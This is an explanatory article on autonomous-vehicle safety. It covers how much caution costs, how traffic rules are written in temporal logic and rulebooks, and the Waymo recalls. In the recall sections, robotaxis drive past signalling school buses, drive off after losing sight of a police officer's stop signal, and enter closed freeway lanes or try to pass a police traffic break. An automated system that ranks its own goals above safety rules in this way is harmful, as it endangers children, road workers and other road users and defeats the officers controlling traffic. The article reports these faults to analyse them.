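A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 mph and 14 mph comes from the car braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. Speed on approach has an even larger effect, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the same braking over the same distance, the Waymo would have stopped short of the girl if it had started from 15 mph. The attentive human would have stopped short from 10 mph. (This assumes that the girl appears at the same distance ahead in each case, and that Waymo's figures are right.)

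Some early critics said the car was speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* put the limit at 15 mph. The NTSB placed the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* replied that the car had probably been above 15 mph moments earlier. It may have been, but the published facts don't settle it. The car had just made a turn, and a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² takes a car from 15 to 17 mph in about 6 metres (20 feet), so it could have passed 15 mph after leaving the slower zone.

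On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The opening document, NHTSA (2026), also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The agency later asked how Waymo's cars identify school zones and detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions, but the answers are blank.

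The NTSB had not determined a probable cause as of September. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the NHTSA investigation without giving an outcome. So it is still unknown whether the car was going 17 mph because its software had allowed for hidden children or because it was still speeding up after the turn.

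Crash statistics avoid the starting-speed problem because they cover all of a car's driving, including how fast it approaches a hazard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in four cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, which suggests that they keep a safe distance. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA argues that beating it is too low a standard. The figures also do not separate out streets near schools, so they are weak evidence about caution there.

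### The cost of caution

Slowing down delays the trip, so a robotaxi can't practically pass every parked car at walking pace. Trautman and Krause's 2010 paper on robots in crowds, *Unfreezing the Robot*, describes an extreme case called the freezing robot problem. As a crowd gets denser, the areas where each person might walk spread out and overlap until they cover every route. The planner then finds no safe path, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

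Trautman and Krause argued that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd even if it predicts each person's path very well, because there may be no gap unless people make one. Pedestrians get through by adjusting to each other. The robot therefore has to forecast how people will react to its own movement, and move partly on the expectation that they will make room.

A robotaxi that counts on others to make room is relying on their good behaviour, which conflicts with the advice to allow for violations. RSS handles this conflict with its limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a careful car need not wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, because a car that did would block traffic. A robotaxi may merge if the driver behind can avoid hitting it by braking at b_min, so the choice between 4 and 6 m/s² for b_min also affects how long the robotaxi waits.

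An automated vehicle's caution may also change how other people behave. Millard-Ball argued this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken. A pedestrian and a driver both want to go first but would rather give way than collide. With human drivers, many pedestrians wait even where they have priority, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop.

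Suppose a pedestrian values the time saved by stepping out at 1 and the harm of a collision at 10,000. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10,000, and few people would trust an unknown driver that far. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi always yields, that chance falls towards zero, so they can step out whenever they like and will do so more often without the right of way.

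Millard-Ball saw a possible benefit in this, because streets where pedestrians go first might be pleasant, though robotaxis would be slow there. Cities could instead respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or people could keep driving themselves because it would be faster.

The argument is based on a model rather than measurements, and "always yields" is too strong. At 17 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs between 8 and 9 metres to stop, so even a cautious car at that speed cannot stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that. The Waymo in Santa Monica braked for the girl but still hit her. Pedestrians who rely on robotaxis to yield must also be able to tell them from human-driven cars, at least while both use the same streets.

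Developers can make a car more assertive, for instance by letting it creep forward at a busy crosswalk instead of waiting until the crosswalk is clear. This may persuade some people to wait. But a pedestrian who knows that the car will brake has little reason to give way, and developers can't sensibly threaten that it won't.

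## Writing traffic rules with exceptions and priorities

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned the traffic rule on following distance into a formula in RSS. Most traffic rules, such as those about solid lines, yellow lights or school buses, are still written only in words, and many have exceptions or conflict with other rules. Someone has to write them in a form that software can test before a planner can apply them or a program can check afterwards whether the car obeyed them.

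### From a sentence to a formula

Researchers often use temporal logic to write traffic rules. It adds symbols for time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), by Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, uses a version called linear temporal logic. Its main symbols mean "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" (○) and "until" (U).

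In this notation, the rule against crossing a solid line is:

□ (solid → ¬cross)

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means "always, if the line beside the car is solid, then the car does not cross it". A program can check a planned or recorded trajectory one moment at a time, and the formula is false if the car is crossing a solid line at any moment.

Someone still has to define the terms in a logical formula. "Crossing" a line might mean that a tyre touches the paint, or perhaps only that the car's body is on the far side. Two developers could use the same formula but define its terms differently, and so disagree about whether a particular drive was lawful. Esterle and colleagues treat writing the logical form ("codification") and defining each term ("concretization") as separate jobs.

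They also divide each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes the lawful behaviour. An exception can then go into the premise:

□ ((solid ∧ ¬stalled) → ¬cross)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so this version is "always, if the line is solid and no stalled vehicle is blocking the lane, then the car does not cross".

These formulas are either true or false. Manas and colleagues also describe signal temporal logic, which measures how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule, or how badly it breaks the rule. For example, a car following at 53 metres where the rule requires 50 has a margin of 3 metres. The margin helps a planner tell a slight breach from a serious one.

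Manas and colleagues mention one project that added a 5% tolerance to speed limits to match police enforcement. That formula describes the speeds police tolerate, which are slightly higher than the law allows.

### What Dutch traffic law leaves open

Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, examined how much of Dutch traffic law could be formalised. Dutch law is a fairly easy case because its rules are concrete and few, seldom change, and hardly ever depend on what a driver was thinking, but he still found several obstacles.

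Some terms are vague. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, since a literal reading would require cars to drive right against the kerb. A yellow light means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and about 16 if it brakes hard at 6 m/s². Whether a car 25 metres from the light must stop when it turns yellow therefore depends on how hard a reasonable driver would brake.

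Exceptions are easier to handle when the legislator wrote them down. For example, Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but everyone must give way to a tram. A program can apply the usual legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one.

The Dutch Road Traffic Act also contains a much broader exception in Article 5, which forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or may do so. The Act ranks above the detailed traffic regulations, so Article 5 overrides any regulation that would cause danger or obstruction if followed. It also forbids dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. A formal version of the solid-line rule would therefore need a test for danger and obstruction, the vaguest terms in the code.

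Article 5 does not settle what the robotaxi behind the delivery van should do, either. The article forbids both impeding and endangering traffic, but waiting impedes it and crossing the line may endanger it. Prakken acknowledges that safety and efficiency, the two purposes of traffic law, can conflict. In one of his examples, Californian police stopped a self-driving Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Prakken concludes that driving this way would have broken Article 5 in the Netherlands.

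The regulations resolve many conflicts between rules. Traffic signs have priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and an authorised official's instructions over both signs and rules. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. But the regulations did not specify whether a driver who is reversing or changing lanes must give way even to someone who would normally have to yield. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the driver must, which a programmer working only from the regulations would not have known.

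Other rules require common sense. Drivers may not cut through a funeral procession, so a car has to recognise one. One Dutch court remarked that cyclists in a large city like Amsterdam often ride in the dark without lights, which affects what a driver there should expect. (Prakken doubted that cars could make such judgements, but his evidence about their perception dates from around 2014.)

His broadest point is that traffic law should guide an automated vehicle's behaviour without fully determining it. In his example, a driver illegally changes lanes to pass a stationary vehicle when nobody is coming the other way, and most people accept this. Even a perfect translation of the law would therefore establish only that the robotaxi may not pass the van, and its developer would still have to decide whether it should.

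Prakken considers three ways to make a car obey the law: building it so that it cannot misbehave, giving it the ability to reason about the rules, or training it on examples. He argues that all three still need the law translated into formal rules, because whether an action is lawful often depends on how several rules rank against one another. For a trained system, the formal rules would serve as a specification to test it against.

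### Exceptions in layers

Writing every exception into a rule's premise makes the formula longer. The software also loses some information, because it counts a car that crosses the line to pass a stalled vehicle as having obeyed the rule.

In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke keep the base rule intact and put the exceptions in layers above it. In the solid-line example from Manas and colleagues, "do not cross" is the base rule, and the exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution is the layer above. The software checks the base rule first and, if the car has broken it, checks whether an exception applies.

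A robotaxi that stays behind a stalled van complies with the base rule. One that crosses carefully to pass the van breaks the rule with a justification. One that crosses to overtake a slow cyclist breaks it without a justification, unless there is also an exception for cyclists. The software can log which exception it relied on, so an investigator has something specific to dispute. A developer can also add an exception, such as one for a fallen tree, without rewriting the base rule.

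Manas and Paschke link the conditions to sensor data and tested the method by monitoring vehicle trajectories in several traffic scenarios. A developer would still need a testable substitute for "stalled", such as "stationary for ten seconds with its hazard lights on". Under that definition, the exception would wrongly include a van waiting in a traffic jam with its hazard lights on and exclude a broken-down van whose battery was too flat to power them.

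In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner formalise part of the UK Highway Code in a restricted form of English that translates into a programming language. Because no list of exceptions can cover everything, they supplement the explicit exceptions with a general condition for abnormal situations, which the car may invoke while driving. If a camera records the car breaking a rule, a separate program called the validator receives the car's view of the scene and its reasons for breaking the rule, then decides whether to penalise it.

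This resembles how police and courts treat human drivers, but the validator relies heavily on what the car reports. If the car misclassified a queue as a stalled van, its justification would still look sound. Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensor output is correct and leave perception out of their framework. They also give each car penalty points that make it less likely to break rules as its record gets worse. That could discourage careless violations, but it might also make a car with a bad record wait when crossing the line would be safer.

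### Rulebooks

An exception settles only a conflict that somebody foresaw, so for other conflicts a planner needs to know which rule matters more. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

They define a rule as a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number, r(x), called the violation measure. The measure is zero if the outcome fully complies with the rule and increases as the violation gets worse. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

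The way a violation is measured affects what the car does once it has to break a rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the simplest measure is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 if it does not. But once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down does not reduce this measure. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit instead, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can.

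A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a pre-order, a kind of ranking that may be incomplete. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or they may be incomparable, meaning they have no ranking relative to each other.

The ranking of rules gives a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

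In other words, outcome x may do worse than outcome y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When every rule has its own place in the ranking, this works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

If the ranking of rules is incomplete, some outcomes can't be compared, and the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider an incomplete ranking an advantage because an authority could publish a base rulebook that ranks only the rules it cares about, and each country or developer could refine it. They prove that adding a missing ranking, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference set by the original rulebook. Adding a new rule anywhere else might reverse one.

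The ranking can also account for blame. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop in time and must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would be someone else's, so the car stays in its lane. Strictly applied, this ranking would also make the car choose a severe crash that someone else caused over a minor one that it caused itself. Who should choose the ranking is a separate question from how to write it down.

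### Three ways to deal with the van

A simplified version of the blocked street shows how the robotaxi's choice depends on the ranking of its rules. Suppose the delivery van has left a narrow gap inside the robotaxi's lane, a pedestrian is standing next to the van, and nobody is coming the other way. The robotaxi can wait behind the van, cross the solid line to go around it, or squeeze through the gap. Squeezing through would leave 0.6 metres between the robotaxi and the pedestrian, but its clearance rule requires 1 metre.

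| Option | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 s | 120 s |
| Cross wide | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.4 m | 0 s | 0 s |

If clearance ranks first, the line second and delay third, the planner starts by rejecting the squeeze, because only that option breaks the clearance rule. It then rejects crossing wide, which breaks the line rule, so the car waits.

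If the delay rule ranks above the line rule, the planner still rejects the squeeze first and then rejects waiting, so the car crosses wide. An exception for stalled vehicles has the same effect under either order, because the four seconds over the line no longer count as a violation and crossing wide breaks no rule. If the rulebook ranks clearance first but does not rank the line and delay rules against each other, the planner must reject the squeeze but can either wait or cross wide.

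Many planners instead add everything up. Each violation gets a weight, and the planner picks the option with the lowest total. With weights of 1 for each second of delay, 25 for each second over the line and 200 for each missing metre of clearance, the totals are:

- Wait: 120 × 1 = 120
- Cross wide: 4 × 25 = 100
- Squeeze past: 0.4 × 200 = 80

The car squeezes past the pedestrian, an option that both full rankings rejected at the first step. Because the shortfall is only 0.4 metres, a weight of 200 is too low to prevent this. The developer would have to raise the weight above 250, or above 1,000 if the gap were wider and the shortfall only 0.1 metres. Whatever the weight, the car will accept a shortfall that is small enough.

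A strict ranking has the opposite fault. If clearance ranks highest and the car cannot cross the line, it would wait two minutes to avoid passing one centimetre too close. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car would wait behind the van for an hour. If avoiding delay ranks above that rule, it would cross the line to save a single second.

Choosing the rules more carefully can avoid some of this. The developer could split delay in two and rank clearance first, then delay beyond 60 seconds, then the line, then any remaining delay. The robotaxi would then cross the line to pass a van that will stay for two minutes but wait for one that will leave in 30 seconds. The 60-second limit sets how much delay justifies crossing the line, and the planner has to predict how long the van will stay.

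### Finding a plan that breaks the least

The table gives the planner three options, but a real planner has to search among a huge number of possible paths. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) propose a way to do this with a rulebook that ranks every rule and allows several rules to share a rank.

Their software first searches for a path that satisfies every rule within the limits of the car's brakes and steering. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and searches again. In their example, comfort ranks lowest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle rank, and avoiding collisions ranks highest. The software would relax comfort first, then the two middle rules while restoring comfort, then all three. It would relax the rule against collisions only if that failed. At each step it keeps violations as small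 as it can, so a car that had to leave its lane would go no further over the line than necessary.

On the blocked street, no path satisfies all three rules. If clearance ranks first and delay last, the software relaxes the delay rule, finds that waiting satisfies the other two, and stops searching before it checks any path that crosses the line. If the line rule ranked last, the software would relax that rule first and find the wide path.

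Xiao and colleagues also use the method to judge a drive afterwards. A trajectory passes if it breaks no rules or if the software cannot find a better one, so a car does not fail for breaking a rule when every alternative was worse. They admit that the test is harsh, because a car would fail even if the alternative were only slightly better, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

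The number of combinations doubles with each additional rank, so three ranks require up to 8 searches and ten require up to 1,024. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Veer, Leung and colleagues, mostly researchers at the chip company Nvidia, avoided this growth by returning to a weighted sum. They give a path a reward for each rule it satisfies, and the rewards grow so steeply with rank that no combination of lower-ranked rules can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

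With three rules and a growth factor of 2.01, the rewards are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0. A path that satisfies only the top rule gets 8.1, and one that satisfies only the other two gets 6.0. On the blocked street with delay ranked last, waiting scores 12.2, crossing wide 10.1 and squeezing past 6.0, so the car waits, as the strict ranking requires. (The full formula includes a small term that separates paths satisfying the same rules.) This sum preserves the ranking because each reward depends only on whether the path satisfies that rule. The earlier sum depended on the size of each violation, so a small breach of an important rule carried only a small penalty.

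In simulation, the planner compared 7,776 rough paths in under 0.04 seconds, refined the best one, and produced about 7 to 10 plans a second. The refinement step replaces the sharp boundary between satisfying and breaking a rule with a smooth curve, so the proof that the ranking holds applies only approximately in that step. The tests gave the planner the future movements of all the other vehicles, which a car on the road would have to predict.

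### The school-bus recall

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. The part of the rule that applies once a car has stopped fits the "until" symbol well:

□ ((stopped ∧ signal) → (stopped U ¬signal))

Read aloud, this is "always, if the car has stopped for a bus that is signalling, then it stays stopped until the signal ends". (In the standard definition, "until" also requires the signal to end eventually. If a bus broke down with its lights on, the formula would be false even for a car that never moved. Logicians have a weaker "until" for such cases.)

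In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were still signalling. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one such incident in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

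Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect report it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its software includes features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Some cars had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus when the software determined that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. In Waymo's words, the system then "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". The cars drove on while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

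The features already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

A rulebook is a simple way to understand this, although Waymo has not said whether its software contains an explicit ranking. Suppose one rule is to stay stopped for a signalling bus and another is not to impede priority vehicles. While the software predicted that the bus would stay put, waiting broke neither rule, so their order did not matter. After the change, the software sometimes classified waiting as impeding the bus. The car then had to break one of the rules, and it broke the rule to stay stopped, which protects children. If this is what happened, the rules could have been in the wrong order for a long time without any effect, and testing the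 bus behaviour before August would not have revealed the error.

Waymo's description of the remedy fits this explanation. According to Waymo, the updated software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. The filing does not state whether the company also corrected the prediction that a parked bus was trying to leave.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that the company's cars were passing buses more often. Waymo approved a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they all already had the fix. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations related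 to the fault and no collisions.

The school districts counted more cases. By 5 December, Austin had recorded 20 and Atlanta six, according to CBS News, and Austin's twentieth citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the Austin cases came after the company told the district about a fix. Some of those cars may not have received it yet, since installation took 12 days. The districts' 26 cases are more than twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, so some cases either led to no citation or had a different cause.

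Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo had looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but its filing gives no rates for people or cars, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The Austin district had asked the company to stop driving during school travel hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

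A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to investigate whether the fix had worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency has not yet determined why. The order of priorities cannot explain every case, since one car passed a bus on 12 January 2026 after getting an answer from a remote assistant.

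Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were closed for part of that time, and cars may have passed buses without being cited, as happened in the first known case. Still, an autumn without citations would be a clear improvement on the previous one. Waymo's statement also implies that citations continued for some months after the November fix.

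### Deriving rules from legal text

Waymo's fault involved two rules and one software change, whereas a full traffic code has hundreds of provisions. Manas and colleagues note that most researchers formalise only part of a traffic code, such as the highway rules, and that encoding a whole code and keeping it up to date would be daunting.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tried to automate the work with a large language model. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and gave each one tags, such as "T-intersection", that describe when it applies. When the car encounters a scene, the system retrieves every provision whose tags are all present. The language model then turns those provisions into a list of what the car must and must not do.

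Without special training, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. For instance, it often tagged a provision that mentioned traffic lights as being about intersections, even if the text did not mention an intersection. After the researchers trained a short set of prompts for each tag, the model found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of the tags it assigned were correct.

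The researchers then compared the system's requirements with ones that people had derived by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording was 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, about twice the score of the best alternative. But overlap in wording is a weak test of legal accuracy, because "may overtake" and "may not overtake" share most of their words. The retrieval step is also fragile, because a car that fails to recognise a work zone will not retrieve any provision tagged "work zone".

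The researchers also used the requirements to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around them, in 15 scenarios the researchers had designed to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Seventeen of the 20 (85%) illegally crossed lane markings, including double solid yellow lines. Experts confirmed the monitor's results.

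The systems came from research institutions, so these rates do not apply to commercial robotaxis, and ordinary traffic would provoke fewer violations. Jian and colleagues suspect that many of the systems represent an ambulance or a pedestrian only as an object to avoid hitting, with no information about who has priority. They did not examine the systems' internal workings to test this. They also left justified violations to future work, so a car that crossed a solid line for a good reason would presumably count towards the 85%.

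## When police, road workers or temporary signs replace the usual rule

The rules discussed so far stay the same from one day to the next. A police officer at an intersection can suspend one by raising a hand, and a road crew can close a lane overnight with a row of cones. Developers can specify in advance who may give such instructions and what they override, but not the instructions themselves, which the vehicle has to recognise on the road.

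### Whose instruction comes first

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, ranks the instructions drivers may receive. Signs, signals and road markings override the general traffic rules. Traffic lights override signs that regulate priority, and an authorised official directing traffic overrides all of these. The Dutch regulations Prakken studied follow the same order and also put temporary signs above permanent ones. The United States has not joined the treaty, but California's Vehicle Code similarly requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise.

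Suppose an intersection has a stop sign, a working traffic light and an officer in the middle. If the light is green, a driver may go without stopping for the sign. If the officer then holds up a hand, the driver must stop despite the green light. A programmer could write this complete ranking of officer, light and sign in a few lines of code.

The ranking cannot settle a conflict between two people of equal authority, such as two officers at a crash scene who wave the same car in different directions. To apply the ranking, the vehicle also has to recognize who counts as an official. In many places, a flagger, who controls traffic at roadworks with a hand-held sign, can lawfully stop a car, while a security guard outside a concert usually cannot. The vehicle still has a duty of care when an officer signals it to go. If an officer waves a robotaxi through a red light while a pedestrian is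 still crossing, the robotaxi has to wait.

### What the vehicle has to work out

When a robotaxi approaches a green light and an officer in the intersection is holding up a hand, the software has to detect the officer, judge whether this person has authority, read the gesture, work out which drivers it applies to, decide how long it lasts, and suspend the green light's permission to go. If the software did each of these six steps correctly 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right about 89% of the time.

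The software can fail to detect an officer who is far away, wearing a dark uniform at night, or standing behind a truck. It may also detect the officer only as a pedestrian. That is enough for the vehicle to avoid hitting her, but not for it to obey her raised hand, because a pedestrian's signal has no legal force.

An automated vehicle can detect a person more easily than it can tell whether that person has the authority to direct traffic. A uniform, a patrol car with flashing lights and other drivers obeying the person are all evidence of authority, but a reflective vest is weak evidence because anyone can buy one. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light.

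How sure a robotaxi should be that a person has authority depends on the instruction. If, for example, ignoring a real officer's stop signal is 100 times as bad as stopping for an impostor, the robotaxi should stop when there is more than about a 1% chance that the person has authority. If running a red light on an impostor's signal is 100 times as bad as keeping a real officer waiting, the robotaxi should go only when it is about 99% sure. A prankster could then hold up a robotaxi by raising a hand. On a fast road, where an unnecessary stop can cause a crash, the threshold for stopping would have to be higher.

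Police gestures are partly standardised. The Vienna Convention recommends that a raised arm mean stop for everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely, and that outstretched arms stop anyone whose path crosses the line of the arms. Officers also improvise by pointing, whistling or waving a torch. An officer may stop traffic from one street with her left hand while beckoning traffic from another with her right, so a single camera image shows both "stop" and "go". The software has to follow the movement over time and use the direction of her body and arms to match each hand to a street. Even then, it may be unclear whether a wave to the car in front also applies to the robotaxi behind it.

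An instruction can also remain in force after the gesture ends. Under the convention's recommendation, drivers still have to wait after an official lowers her outstretched arms. A vehicle whose software only checked each new image for a raised or outstretched arm would drive off as soon as the arm came down.

Finally, the planner has to suspend only the overridden rule. If an officer waves a Waymo car through a red light, the company's validation layer has to accept a trajectory that crosses on red, but it should still reject one that comes too close to a pedestrian.

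### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car failed to retain a police officer's instruction to stop, according to the company's account to NHTSA, relayed in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the intersection seemed clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

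The car had detected the officer, recognized her authority, and interpreted the gesture correctly. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that its software did not adequately keep applying an instruction while the person who gave it was temporarily out of view. Uber's software in Tempe had a related flaw, because it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

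The rule that the car needed has the same form as the one for school buses:

□ (told to stop → (stopped U released))

The formula means "always, if an officer has told the car to stop, then it stays stopped until the officer releases it". It works only if "released" refers to something that happens on the road, such as the officer waving the car on. If a programmer defined it as "no stop gesture is visible", the car would be released whenever a passing truck blocked its view of the officer.

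A rough calculation shows why losing sight of the officer is poor evidence of a release. Suppose officers hold a line of traffic for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If cross traffic hides the officer for 5 seconds, the chance that she releases the car in that time is about 15%. If the intersection then looks clear, and it looks clear 90% of the time after a release and 20% of the time while the stop is in force, the probability rises to about 45%. The stop is still more likely than not to be in force, and waiting for the officer to reappear would take only a few seconds.

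Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over this fault. It filed the recall with NHTSA on 19 November, together with a separate one about closed freeway lanes. The remedy is a software update meant to make the cars respond better to people directing traffic at intersections. TecnoAndroid reports that Waymo began installing the update in mid-September, more than four months after the collision. It also reports that the company and NHTSA had been discussing how the cars should handle manual signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

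Waymo has linked only this one collision to the fault. That count excludes cars that moved off too early but hit nothing, so it is a poor measure of how often the cars lost track of an officer.

### Closed ramps and rows of cones

An automated vehicle has to interpret the row of cones along a closed lane as a barrier, even though the row is mostly empty space. The US manual on traffic signs recommends that the gap between these cones, in feet, be no more than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway, that allows gaps of 130 feet, or about 40 metres. If the software treats cones only as objects to avoid hitting, there is plenty of room for it to steer the vehicle between them.

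Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, which improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

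On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes an account from Elliot Slade, who was riding in a robotaxi in May when it drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade recalled seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up.

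Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. It said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had "inappropriately" given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

These causes need different repairs. If a car doesn't recognise a closure, reordering its rules won't help, because the rule against entering closed lanes never applies. Better recognition won't help if the car already recognises the closure but gives priority to avoiding another hazard. In rulebook terms, this second fault resembles the one behind the school-bus recall, where the cars prioritised moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped. Waymo did not specify the other hazards, but a slow or merging vehicle ahead may have made an empty lane behind the cones look safer.

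The remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in that situation. Apart from the software changes, Waymo introduced better ways to identify planned closures and allowed remote assistants to do more if a car entered a construction zone. It started installing the update on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

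### The failures in autumn 2026

Similar incidents happened again in October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, based on the company's filing. According to Tiền Phong, the cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The eight incidents probably include those on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and 6 November, when a car tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280.

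The patrol was carrying out a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on and hold everyone behind them while a crew clears the road ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter reports that the robotaxi reached the front of the held traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap to block it. Rivers adds that the robotaxi briefly used the shoulder. It eventually returned to the line of traffic. The highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, so the officers could only use their own cars to stop the robotaxi.

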